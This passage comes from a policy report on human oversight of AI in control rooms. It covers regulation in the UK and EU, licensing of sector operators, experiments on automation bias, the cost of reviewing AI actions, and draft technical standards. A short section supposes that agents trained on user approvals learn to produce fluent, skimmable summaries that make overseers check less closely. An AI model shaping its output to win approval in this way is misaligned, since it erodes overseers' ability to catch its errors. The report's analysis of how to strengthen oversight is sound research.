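Level 3 is further off. EASA explores it in a proposed new issue of its concept paper, including operations where the person is at a remote site or not present at all. Experience with conventional automation suggests that EASA will be cautious. Researchers working for the agency concluded in 2025 that they could not show that an airliner cruising with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as one with two.

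Aviation professionals have mixed feelings about working with AI. In an EASA survey about eight hypothetical uses, their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. Participants worried that people would lose their skills if AI took over their tasks. A strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

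The United Kingdom has no general AI law. ONR regulates nuclear sites, Ofgem regulates energy companies and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates flying. General safety law covers the rest. For example, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, including from dangers caused by AI that controls equipment. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), but none is dedicated to it.

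Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks this is not enough. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and recommends an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee also objects that large AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find the risks. A small water company that buys a dosing model would have this problem.

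The committee's best-known remark about oversight is that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee was writing about automated decisions that affect individuals. It wanted the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

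Both standards suit a control room, although the committee did not have one in mind. Rules that put a licensed operator at a reactor's controls require presence and competence and confer authority, so they do better than a rule that requires only a human in the loop. Independence is harder to ensure, because it depends on whether the operator has instruments separate from the AI.

For most of 2026, ministers have left open the possibility of further AI regulation. In September, a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond. But in its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the continuing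 role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Ten days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that international agreement should come before a British AI law. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, and effective human oversight is one of its four themes. The main concern behind it is advanced AI that helps build more advanced AI, so the compact may be of little use to a water company. Business Quarter notes that the government has set no timetable for domestic legislation.

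The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further in defending the present system. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he called mandatory independent checks before the release of AI products "counter-productive", because Britain depends on American systems and should not make them harder to obtain. If nobody outside the developer has to test a model before its release, more of the checking falls to the utility that installs it and to the utility's regulator.

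The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps that sector regulators would struggle to close, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous AI. The report mainly concerns the most advanced models, but both measures would also be useful in infrastructure. ONR can order a nuclear site to stop an unsafe operation, whatever software is involved, but it has no similar power over a company that sells the same faulty model to power stations, ports and hospitals.

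### Are sector rules stronger than AI laws?

Sector rules for control-room staff are usually stricter than the oversight requirements in AI laws. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training, whereas a reactor operator in the United States has to pass an exam. South Korea's AI Basic Act lets companies assign supervision to an employee with other duties, while US nuclear rules set a minimum crew size and limit crew members' working hours.

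American pipeline rules come closest to dealing with workload, which AI laws hardly address. At least once a year, a pipeline company must review how much activity it directs to each controller, so that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. If an AI system started sending a controller 40 proposals an hour, the company should discover the overload at its next review. The company must also define who has the authority to overrule a controller's technical decisions.

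Sector rules also avoid many of the arguments about scope. A utility must put a certified operator on duty whether or not its AI counts as a safety component or as high-impact. The requirement also applies if the utility built the AI for itself or if the model was on the market before a certain date, two cases where the AI laws are weak.

The AI laws regulate the design of the AI system more strongly than the sector rules do. Article 14 requires the provider to design AI that people can understand and interrupt, and it can apply to a software company that no energy or water regulator supervises. An operator's licence does not make the AI's output easier to interpret. A sector regulator can tell a utility not to use a product the utility cannot oversee, but a small utility may have little power to make the supplier change the product.

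AI could also weaken rules written for people who make decisions. Under US federal guidelines, states should certify everyone at a public water system who makes decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health. A certified operator must also be available for each shift. If AI takes over the dosing, fewer people make such decisions, so fewer need certificates. The remaining operator has to be available, but not necessarily at the plant. A utility could therefore follow these rules and still have nobody who regularly doses water by hand.

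Coverage is the other weakness, because the strictest rules follow the history of each industry rather than the danger its AI poses now.

| Sector | Who must be qualified | Who certifies them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Reactor operators and their supervisors | The regulator in the United States and Canada; the company in Britain |
| High-voltage grids | Real-time control staff | NERC in North America; the grid company in the EU |
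| Aviation | Pilots and air traffic controllers | Aviation authorities |
| Drinking water | Treatment operators in the United States and South Korea; England has no national licence | US states; the South Korean government |
| Data centres | Generally nobody | Nobody |

NERC's electricity standards are mostly limited to the high-voltage grid. State rules, which vary, cover the local networks that deliver power to homes. AI could cause a citywide blackout through either the high-voltage grid or the local networks.

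The clearest gap is in data centres. They must follow fire and electrical safety laws, but the person who watches the AI that runs the cooling generally needs no licence, even if hospitals and banks depend on the servers. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate large data centres, and the government proposed an amendment in October to help it learn from AI-related cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Because the bill's purpose is security, it could require a data centre to report an attack on its cooling system, but not to employ someone who can run the cooling when the AI fails.

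## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

A law or a licence can require a qualified person to oversee an AI system, but neither guarantees that the person will notice when the AI is wrong. In experiments, people catch some errors but miss many, especially when the system has usually been right. However, few of these experiments tested working control-room staff, and one of the most realistic found no harm from automation.

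### Taking over after a fault

In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015), Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues had 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory run a simulated chemical plant. Only four had worked as process operators. After a day of training, they ran the plant in four sessions at four levels of automation, while orders changed and equipment failed. The researchers measured how long any reading was outside its permitted range.

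| Level of automation | Seconds out of range in the minute after production resumed with a new order | Seconds out of range in the minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Software proposes corrections and the person confirms them | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| The person chooses which parts to automate | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Full automation, with the person watching | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Automation made routine work much smoother, but after a fault the fully automated plant spent almost three times as long out of range as the manual one, and safety shutdowns were about twice as common. The task explains part of the gap, because people using full automation had to switch the faulty pump to manual before they could correct it.

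The participants faced two faults every 20 minutes, so they knew to expect them. Someone who has watched a reliable system for six months has no such warning and would probably take longer than 17 seconds. Across all levels of automation, the average time out of range after a fault ran from 2 seconds for the best participant to 35 seconds for the worst.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. In those studies, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what the system was doing and coped worse when it failed. Psychologists call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies involved real operators doing complex work.

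*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports tests of licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. As the degree of automation rose, the crews' situation awareness improved and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

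Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, which helped crews work through a procedure, never did. With only eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference. To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

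The nuclear experiment tested how crews used a working tool to handle a broken valve. Noticing that the tool itself is wrong is a different task, which the experiment did not test, and this limit matters most for AI oversight. The experiment is still good evidence that automation does not necessarily make a trained crew inattentive.

### Too many alarms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group saw every alarm, while another had a system that put the important ones first. In two scenarios with few alarms, prioritisation made no significant difference to the error rate. In the third, when the reactor began to overheat and many alarms appeared at once, the group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors.

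The analysis included only 22 people in one group and 23 in the other, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the result fits the concern about false alarms in CISA's guidance. It also suggests that a utility should test its alarm system under difficult conditions, because a poor system may work as well as a good one on a quiet day.

### Cockpits and grid control rooms

Pilots have taken part in more of this research than grid operators. In an experiment in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport to divert to. The AI recommended Hanover, which was a poor choice because of heavy traffic that the system did not take into account. Without AI, one pilot in eight chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With the AI, six, four or three in eight did so, depending on which of three designs they used.

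Only the first of these differences is hard to attribute to chance. If the AI had no effect, a gap as large as six against one would arise about 2% of the time, compared with 14% for four against one and 28% for three against one. The experiment therefore shows that AI advice can distract pilots from an obvious question, but it cannot show which design is best.

Older flight-simulator studies found that professional pilots overlooked problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without checking them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports an error rate of around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the mistake.

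Comparable figures are missing for power grids. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, and they decide what to do. But the paper does not measure how often operators spot a bad plan. A regulator that wants this information would have to collect the data itself or use figures from other fields.

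### Evidence from medicine and other work

The clearest figures on automation bias come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

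| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. Other medical studies found similar effects of varying size. In one that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias when using an advanced language model.

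In a larger experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure. Some participants also saw notes on the relevant patient data, which did not support the wrong prediction, but the notes had little effect.

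The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra work. A control room can create the same incentive if operators can accept a proposal with one click but have to explain a rejection in writing.

### How far these results apply to operators

Ordinary volunteers may be worse overseers than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and had good reason to hurry. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their usual work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

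In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on an easy identification task. Their odds of doing so were about 60% lower, after adjusting for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. Cadets may differ from the public in other ways, so their training may not explain the whole gap.

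Students can still help to identify designs that overload people. *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three experiments for the US nuclear regulator, in which students did simplified versions of control-room tasks. The tasks made similar mental demands on students and experienced operators. But similar workload does not imply similar skill at catching errors, and a student's error rate is a poor estimate of an operator's. The regulator also gathers data from formerly licensed operators.

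The other big difference is how often the AI fails. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a dosing controller. Errors that frequent give people good reason to become suspicious, whereas operators who rarely see one have little reason to keep checking and might do worse than the experiment suggests. But operators often have independent instruments, and a physical process may show signs of trouble in time to correct it. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, concludes from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts verify less even when a system is highly accurate.

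### Whether people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse experiments in which people worked with generative AI, and compared the results with their 2024 analysis of mostly older systems. They express differences in standard deviations, where 0.5 is a medium-sized effect.

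| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results included | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but on average the two together do worse than the better of them would alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss in experiments from 2022 and 2023. That could have meant the loss was shrinking as AI improved, but the 2026 result makes this less likely because it draws on almost entirely different and newer studies.

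In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they caution that this does not prove that dividing the task caused the better results.

These results are only limited evidence against human oversight. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, and the 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models, which are common in control rooms. It also combines measures as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight can achieve: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. The meta-analyses test the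 third, which is the most demanding. A waterworks might reasonably accept slightly worse dosing on ordinary days if its operators prevented one poisoning.

### What a 70% catch rate is worth

Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions and gets 10 of them wrong. Reviewers check every action before it takes effect. They catch 70% of the errors and wrongly block 1% of the good actions. These figures are invented because control-room studies don't provide them.

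The reviewers stop seven of the ten errors, along with about 100 of the 9,990 sound actions. Only about one in 15 of the actions they block is wrong, so anyone reading the record might conclude that they are obstructing a good system.

Whether they are depends on the costs. If blocking a sound action costs €1,000, the totals are roughly as follows:

| Cost of each error that gets through | Total without review | Total with review |
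|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €50,000 | €115,000 |
| €14,300 | €143,000 | €143,000 |
| €100,000 | €1 million | €400,000 |
| €1 million | €10 million | €3.1 million |

More generally, review reduces the total cost when

cost of an error / cost of a wrongly blocked action > (1 − p) · b / (p · c)

where p is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and b is the share of good actions that they block. Here the right-hand side is 0.999 × 0.01 / (0.001 × 0.7), or about 14.3. The reviewers' own time raises the threshold. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 500 hours. If an hour costs €60, an error has to cost about €18,600 before review pays for itself.

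The threshold also depends on how well the reviewers and the AI perform. If automation bias cuts the catch rate from 70% to 20%, the threshold rises from €14,300 to about €50,000, not counting the reviewers' time. If the catch rate stays at 70% but the AI improves to one error in 10,000, the threshold rises to about €143,000. Better AI therefore weakens the case for checking everything, even if reviewers stay alert.

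Reviewing fewer actions can help. Suppose people review only the 500 riskiest actions, which contain eight of the ten errors. On average they catch 5.6 errors and wrongly block five good actions, and the threshold falls below €900. But 4.4 errors get through, compared with three under full review, so a utility facing catastrophic errors might still prefer to check everything. For most other work, this is a strong argument for requiring approval only for high-impact actions.

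Blocking a good action can do as much harm as allowing a bad one, for example when a grid urgently needs its batteries to respond. In that case, reviewing all 10,000 actions would increase the number of harmful events from 10 to about 103, because reviewers would miss 3 bad actions and block about 100 good ones. An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors get through. If the three that reviewers miss are the most convincing and most dangerous, a 70% catch rate removes much less than 70% of the harm.

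### Green's argument that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do more harm than good. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) sets out his reasoning. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but nobody has properly tested this assumption, and according to Green, there is no empirical evidence that oversight improves outcomes. The policies therefore leave the danger in place and, in Green's words, "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Agencies can adopt algorithms they should have rejected and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

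Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They add that the law can encourage it. Some protections in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to include a person in the process even if that person doesn't affect the decision.

The 2024 meta-analysis found that people help when they are better at the task than the AI, so the factual part of Green's argument goes too far if it means that people never help. But Green is right that having a person oversee a system doesn't show that the person does it well. The errors of experienced radiologists and pilots show that even experts can do it badly.

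Green was writing about government decisions. In infrastructure, the argument is strongest where an untested human overseer replaces another safeguard, as Japan's plant guidelines could allow. It is weaker for a reactor, because the protection system has to work whether or not an operator notices the problem.

Regulators could answer much of the objection by giving a company credit for an overseer only after it has measured how well that person performs. The World Economic Forum similarly proposes that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

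### Whether AI agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the damage continues after a system is in place, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: the more work a machine does, the less practice people get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergencies when they have to take over.

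Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse because they produce long records of plans, tool use and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Agents also ask for permission so often that users get tired of approving and start to rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they become less able to judge it.

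If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve anything fluent can teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make later users even less likely to look closely.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Experiments support the claims about automation bias and slow takeover. Much of the evidence on agents comes from programmers' own accounts and studies of how they work, and some of the evidence on declining thinking skills comes from studies of essay writing. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it in a control room. Evidence of gradual skill loss among operators is limited because simulator experiments last days, while manual skills may fade over years. People in the Idaho study improved as it went on, but they were practising constantly.

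Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise in real time. The second is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but think that people need the skills they are losing to use those explanations, and that software alone cannot make a shift less exhausting. The third is that AI will become aligned enough not to need close oversight. They reply that this depends on future advances, whereas laws and safety frameworks already require oversight.

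The reply that people will adapt to automation is less convincing for infrastructure than for office work. Nuclear operators have worked with automation for decades, and regulators responded with licences, simulators and repeated tests. This suggests people can adapt if somebody organises and pays for it, but a small waterworks or a data centre has no comparable system.

### What improves oversight

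One remedy is to show people more of what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this in three full-scope simulator studies with licensed nuclear crews. Crews performed better in the first two studies, where the displays showed the activity of local automation such as interlocks and controllers, but not in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures. This is worrying for the oversight of AI agents, which more closely resemble the automation in the third study.

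Outside nuclear power, the record is similarly mixed:

- A meta-analysis described in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also made people more dependent on the automation.
- *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, although some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing.
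- Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found only inconsistent support for the leading model of what an interface should show, which researchers had tested mainly on military tasks.

Hiding automation can be much worse. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers deliberately hid the operation of one automatic function from the pilots. According to the EDPS, the function sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, pilots with little training on it struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed.

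The evidence for drills is more straightforward. In the Idaho experiment, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, even though all participants had already passed a basic test. Participants also tended to do worst in their first session of the day, and a real overseer who suddenly has to take over is always in that position. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, which the World Economic Forum compares to pilots flying without autopilot. At a waterworks, this could mean dosing by hand for a few hours each month. The Idaho experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to unfamiliar faults.

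Training can also address the bias directly. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let overseers remain aware of automation bias, and some evidence suggests that awareness helps. *Check the box!* describes flight-simulator studies in which people performed better when they were accountable for their accuracy, or when researchers explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Crews were just as prone to the bias as individuals, so a utility should not assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one misses.

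Most control rooms have no figure for their reviewers' catch rate, the share of an AI system's errors that reviewers notice. They could estimate it by planting test errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different duties or retraining. If an AI system makes one error in 1,000 actions, a utility would have to wait for about 50,000 actions to observe 50 real errors, but it could plant 50 in a few months. If reviewers caught 35 of the planted errors, their catch rate would probably be between 56% and 81%.

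The planted errors must never reach the equipment, so a utility would need a simulator or a separate approval screen that cannot issue commands. Frequent tests also expose reviewers to more errors than they would normally see, which may keep them alert but makes the measured catch rate overstate how well they would do in normal operation. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors, but no control-room trial has yet shown that this reduces accidents.

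The alarm study and the experiment on the effort of correcting labels indirectly support limits on workload, which also follow from the arithmetic of review queues. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation and shared shifts. A utility could use its own records to decide when people need relief. Amazu and colleagues cite a study in a nuclear research simulator in which software used speech, alarms and screen activity to classify a crew's workload, and was correct 61% of the time. Its accuracy rose to an average of 72% when it was trained on a single operator. Neither level of accuracy is high enough to decide automatically who needs a break, but the number of alarms was among the most useful signals, and every control room can count alarms.

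Finally, a company can measure people and AI together. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing how people respond when the AI performs well, moderately and badly, because a team that does well with good advice may do far worse when the advice is bad. Once the system is in use, the company can check its records to see whether reviewers are spending less and less time on each proposal while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. A reviewer who knows that managers track reading time can leave each proposal open for two minutes before approving it. Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find them.

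## Technical standards and mutual recognition

Technical standards are agreements among engineers in many countries on how to define, build or check something. They allow two countries with different AI laws to ask a supplier for the same test. Most are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. All but one of the main international standards on human oversight of AI are unfinished, and the published one leaves each plant to set the most important numbers.

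### Controllability and human oversight

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The system must show its state well enough for a controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

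In the specification, a transfer of control has two parts. One controller releases the switches, functions or signals that govern the system, and another takes them over. Each transfer takes time and energy and has side effects. Some side effects are irreversible, and ISO/IEC ask designers to consider these carefully in fields such as material processing. The same problem arises when a waterworks has already added a chemical before the transfer.

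The document also says that a system can work as specified and still be unsafe. Similarly, Spain's load shedding worked as intended while the grid collapsed. The document defines a system as "out of control" if it is unsafe and cannot receive or execute instructions, for example because a connection has failed. ISO and IEC add that designers may never identify every state of a deep learning system, so a passed test covers only the conditions the testers thought to try.

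TS 8200 has two gaps as a standard for human oversight. The controller can be "a human or another external agent", so a company could meet the standard with software that supervises other software. The standard also calls for transfers of control within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity but gives no figure.

A second document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is meant to extend TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. It reached the draft stage in November 2025, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed it as under development in July 2026. It will offer guidance, not requirements, so a buyer who wants pass-or-fail criteria will have to write them into the contract.

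### Functional safety and AI

The IEC 61508 family of standards is much older and stricter. It covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as the shutdown system in a chemical plant, and related standards adapt it to particular industries. Engineers first work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk, then assign it one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that a plant rarely needs, the levels are:

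| Level | Permitted failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Safety integrity levels are not assigned to people, but the scale is a useful comparison. When process engineers assess a plant's protections, they often assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, which is the bottom of level 1, the lowest level. An overseer who misses 30% of an AI system's errors would fall below level 1.

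The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC's technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains how AI might be used inside a safety function, and how conventional safety functions can protect equipment that AI controls. The report has no binding requirements. Nemko, a certification company, highlights three of its protections: a backup that does not use AI, a supervisory control that keeps the AI's output within limits, and several AI models whose outputs are combined by voting.

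Voting is the weakest of the three safeguards if the models learned from the same data. Suppose each of three models is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together about 0.03% of the time. But if a tenth of each model's errors come from a shared cause that misleads all three, the figure is about 0.12%, four times as high. A simple limit on the chlorine dose does not depend on the models' training data, so it can catch an error that all three make.

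ISO and IEC are turning this advice into requirements in the TS 22440 series. According to DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems*, the first part will cover AI within safety functions, conventional functions that guard AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Companies will use it alongside existing safety standards. The series was still under development in July 2026, and the comment period on the third part, a collection of examples, had closed in April (ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems*).

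Countries can adopt these texts without a treaty. India adopted the 2024 report word for word as a national standard within months, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Indian and European engineers can therefore work from the same text even though their governments regulate AI differently.

### Turning a requirement into a test

TS 8200 distinguishes functional tests from non-functional ones. For a transfer of control, a functional test would show whether the operator can take over, and a non-functional test could show how long the transfer takes.

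Take a waterworks where AI controls the chlorine pump and the outlet valve. If the AI adds far too much chlorine, the operator must take over and close the valve before the water leaves the plant, while the town lives off stored water. The fastest water takes 20 minutes to get from the pump to the valve. With invented but plausible figures, the worst case might look like this:

| Stage | Longest time allowed |
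|---|---|
| Wrong dose to alarm | 4 minutes |
| Alarm to the operator's decision to take over | 6 minutes |
| Decision to confirmed manual control | 1 minute |
| Valve closes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 13 minutes |

That leaves a margin of seven minutes. An engineer could test it as follows:

1. Start the clock when the dose goes wrong. If it starts at the alarm, the test leaves out the time the sensors need.
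2. Feed false readings and wrong commands into a simulator, or into the real controls with the pump disconnected. Include a frozen sensor, a lost connection and a flood of other alarms.
3. Check that the AI can no longer send commands after the operator takes over, and that the pump never has two controllers or none.
4. Stop the clock when an independent sensor confirms that the valve has closed.
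5. Compare the slowest results with the limit, as well as the average. As the Idaho experiment showed, some people recover from a fault far more slowly than others.

The breakdown also shows what to fix. If the chlorine analyser samples only every 12 minutes, the first stage could take 12 minutes instead of four, raising the total to 21. The plant would then need a faster analyser, because training the operator would not make the alarm sound sooner.

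The engineer must also decide how many successful trials to require. If every trial succeeds, 29 are enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of transfers will meet the limit. Showing 99% takes 299 trials, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. A waterworks could run 29 trials but hardly 3,000, so a test of this kind cannot justify relying on a person as heavily as on a level 3 shutdown system. The calculation also assumes independent trials, so 30 tests of the same two operators prove less, especially if the operators know a fault is coming.

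### Why the European standards are late

Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then have to prove that the product does not comply. An ISO standard alone does not give providers this legal advantage.

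The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The request covers ten areas, including human oversight, risk management and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament.

AI standards are delayed partly because AI is hard to standardise. Galisai (2026), in a white paper on European AI standards, points out that AI can behave unpredictably, depends on its data and changes during its life, and that methods for evaluating it are immature. Engineers do not yet agree on what to measure for much of AI, whereas a standard for a valve can specify a pressure.

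Europe also chose to write more of the standards itself. In 2024 its AI standards committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024). The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, but found that the goals of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, did not match the Act's quality management rules. Separate European standards can follow the Act more closely, but they probably took longer to write, and companies that sell worldwide have two sets to follow.

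In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, the standards bodies skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. A standard might therefore be published with an unworkable handover rule even if an engineer spotted the problem during the enquiry.

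CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI in any sector. Following it can help show that a supplier manages its development properly, but that supplier could still sell a controller that takes too long to hand over to a human operator.

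The secrecy of the process has also drawn complaints. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complainant wanted to know which organisations the experts work for, and wanted consultants to name their clients (European Ombudsman). This matters for control rooms because suppliers' engineers and utilities' operators have different interests in what counts as a fast enough handover.

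### What the human oversight standard must settle

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026. The draft in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers many matters that Article 14 leaves vague, including reaction times, overload, tests for automation bias and the transition to a safe state. It sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no category for prior approval, but it does have separate rules to block biometric identifications that nobody has reviewed.

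For infrastructure, the final text has several difficult questions to answer:

- **Reaction time:** One number cannot suit both a power grid and a waterworks. The standard could require providers to calculate a limit for each use and prove that people can meet it.
- **Actions too fast for people:** The draft has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. If it accepts a provider's word for this, providers could avoid building a usable override. If it demands evidence, they would have to show why an alternative such as preset limits is adequate.
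- **Automation bias:** The standard could accept a questionnaire or demand an experiment with planted errors. If it demands an experiment, someone has to choose a pass mark.
- **The deployer's share:** The draft limits the risk that providers can leave to deployers. A strict limit would stop a supplier from meeting its duties by telling operators to watch everything.

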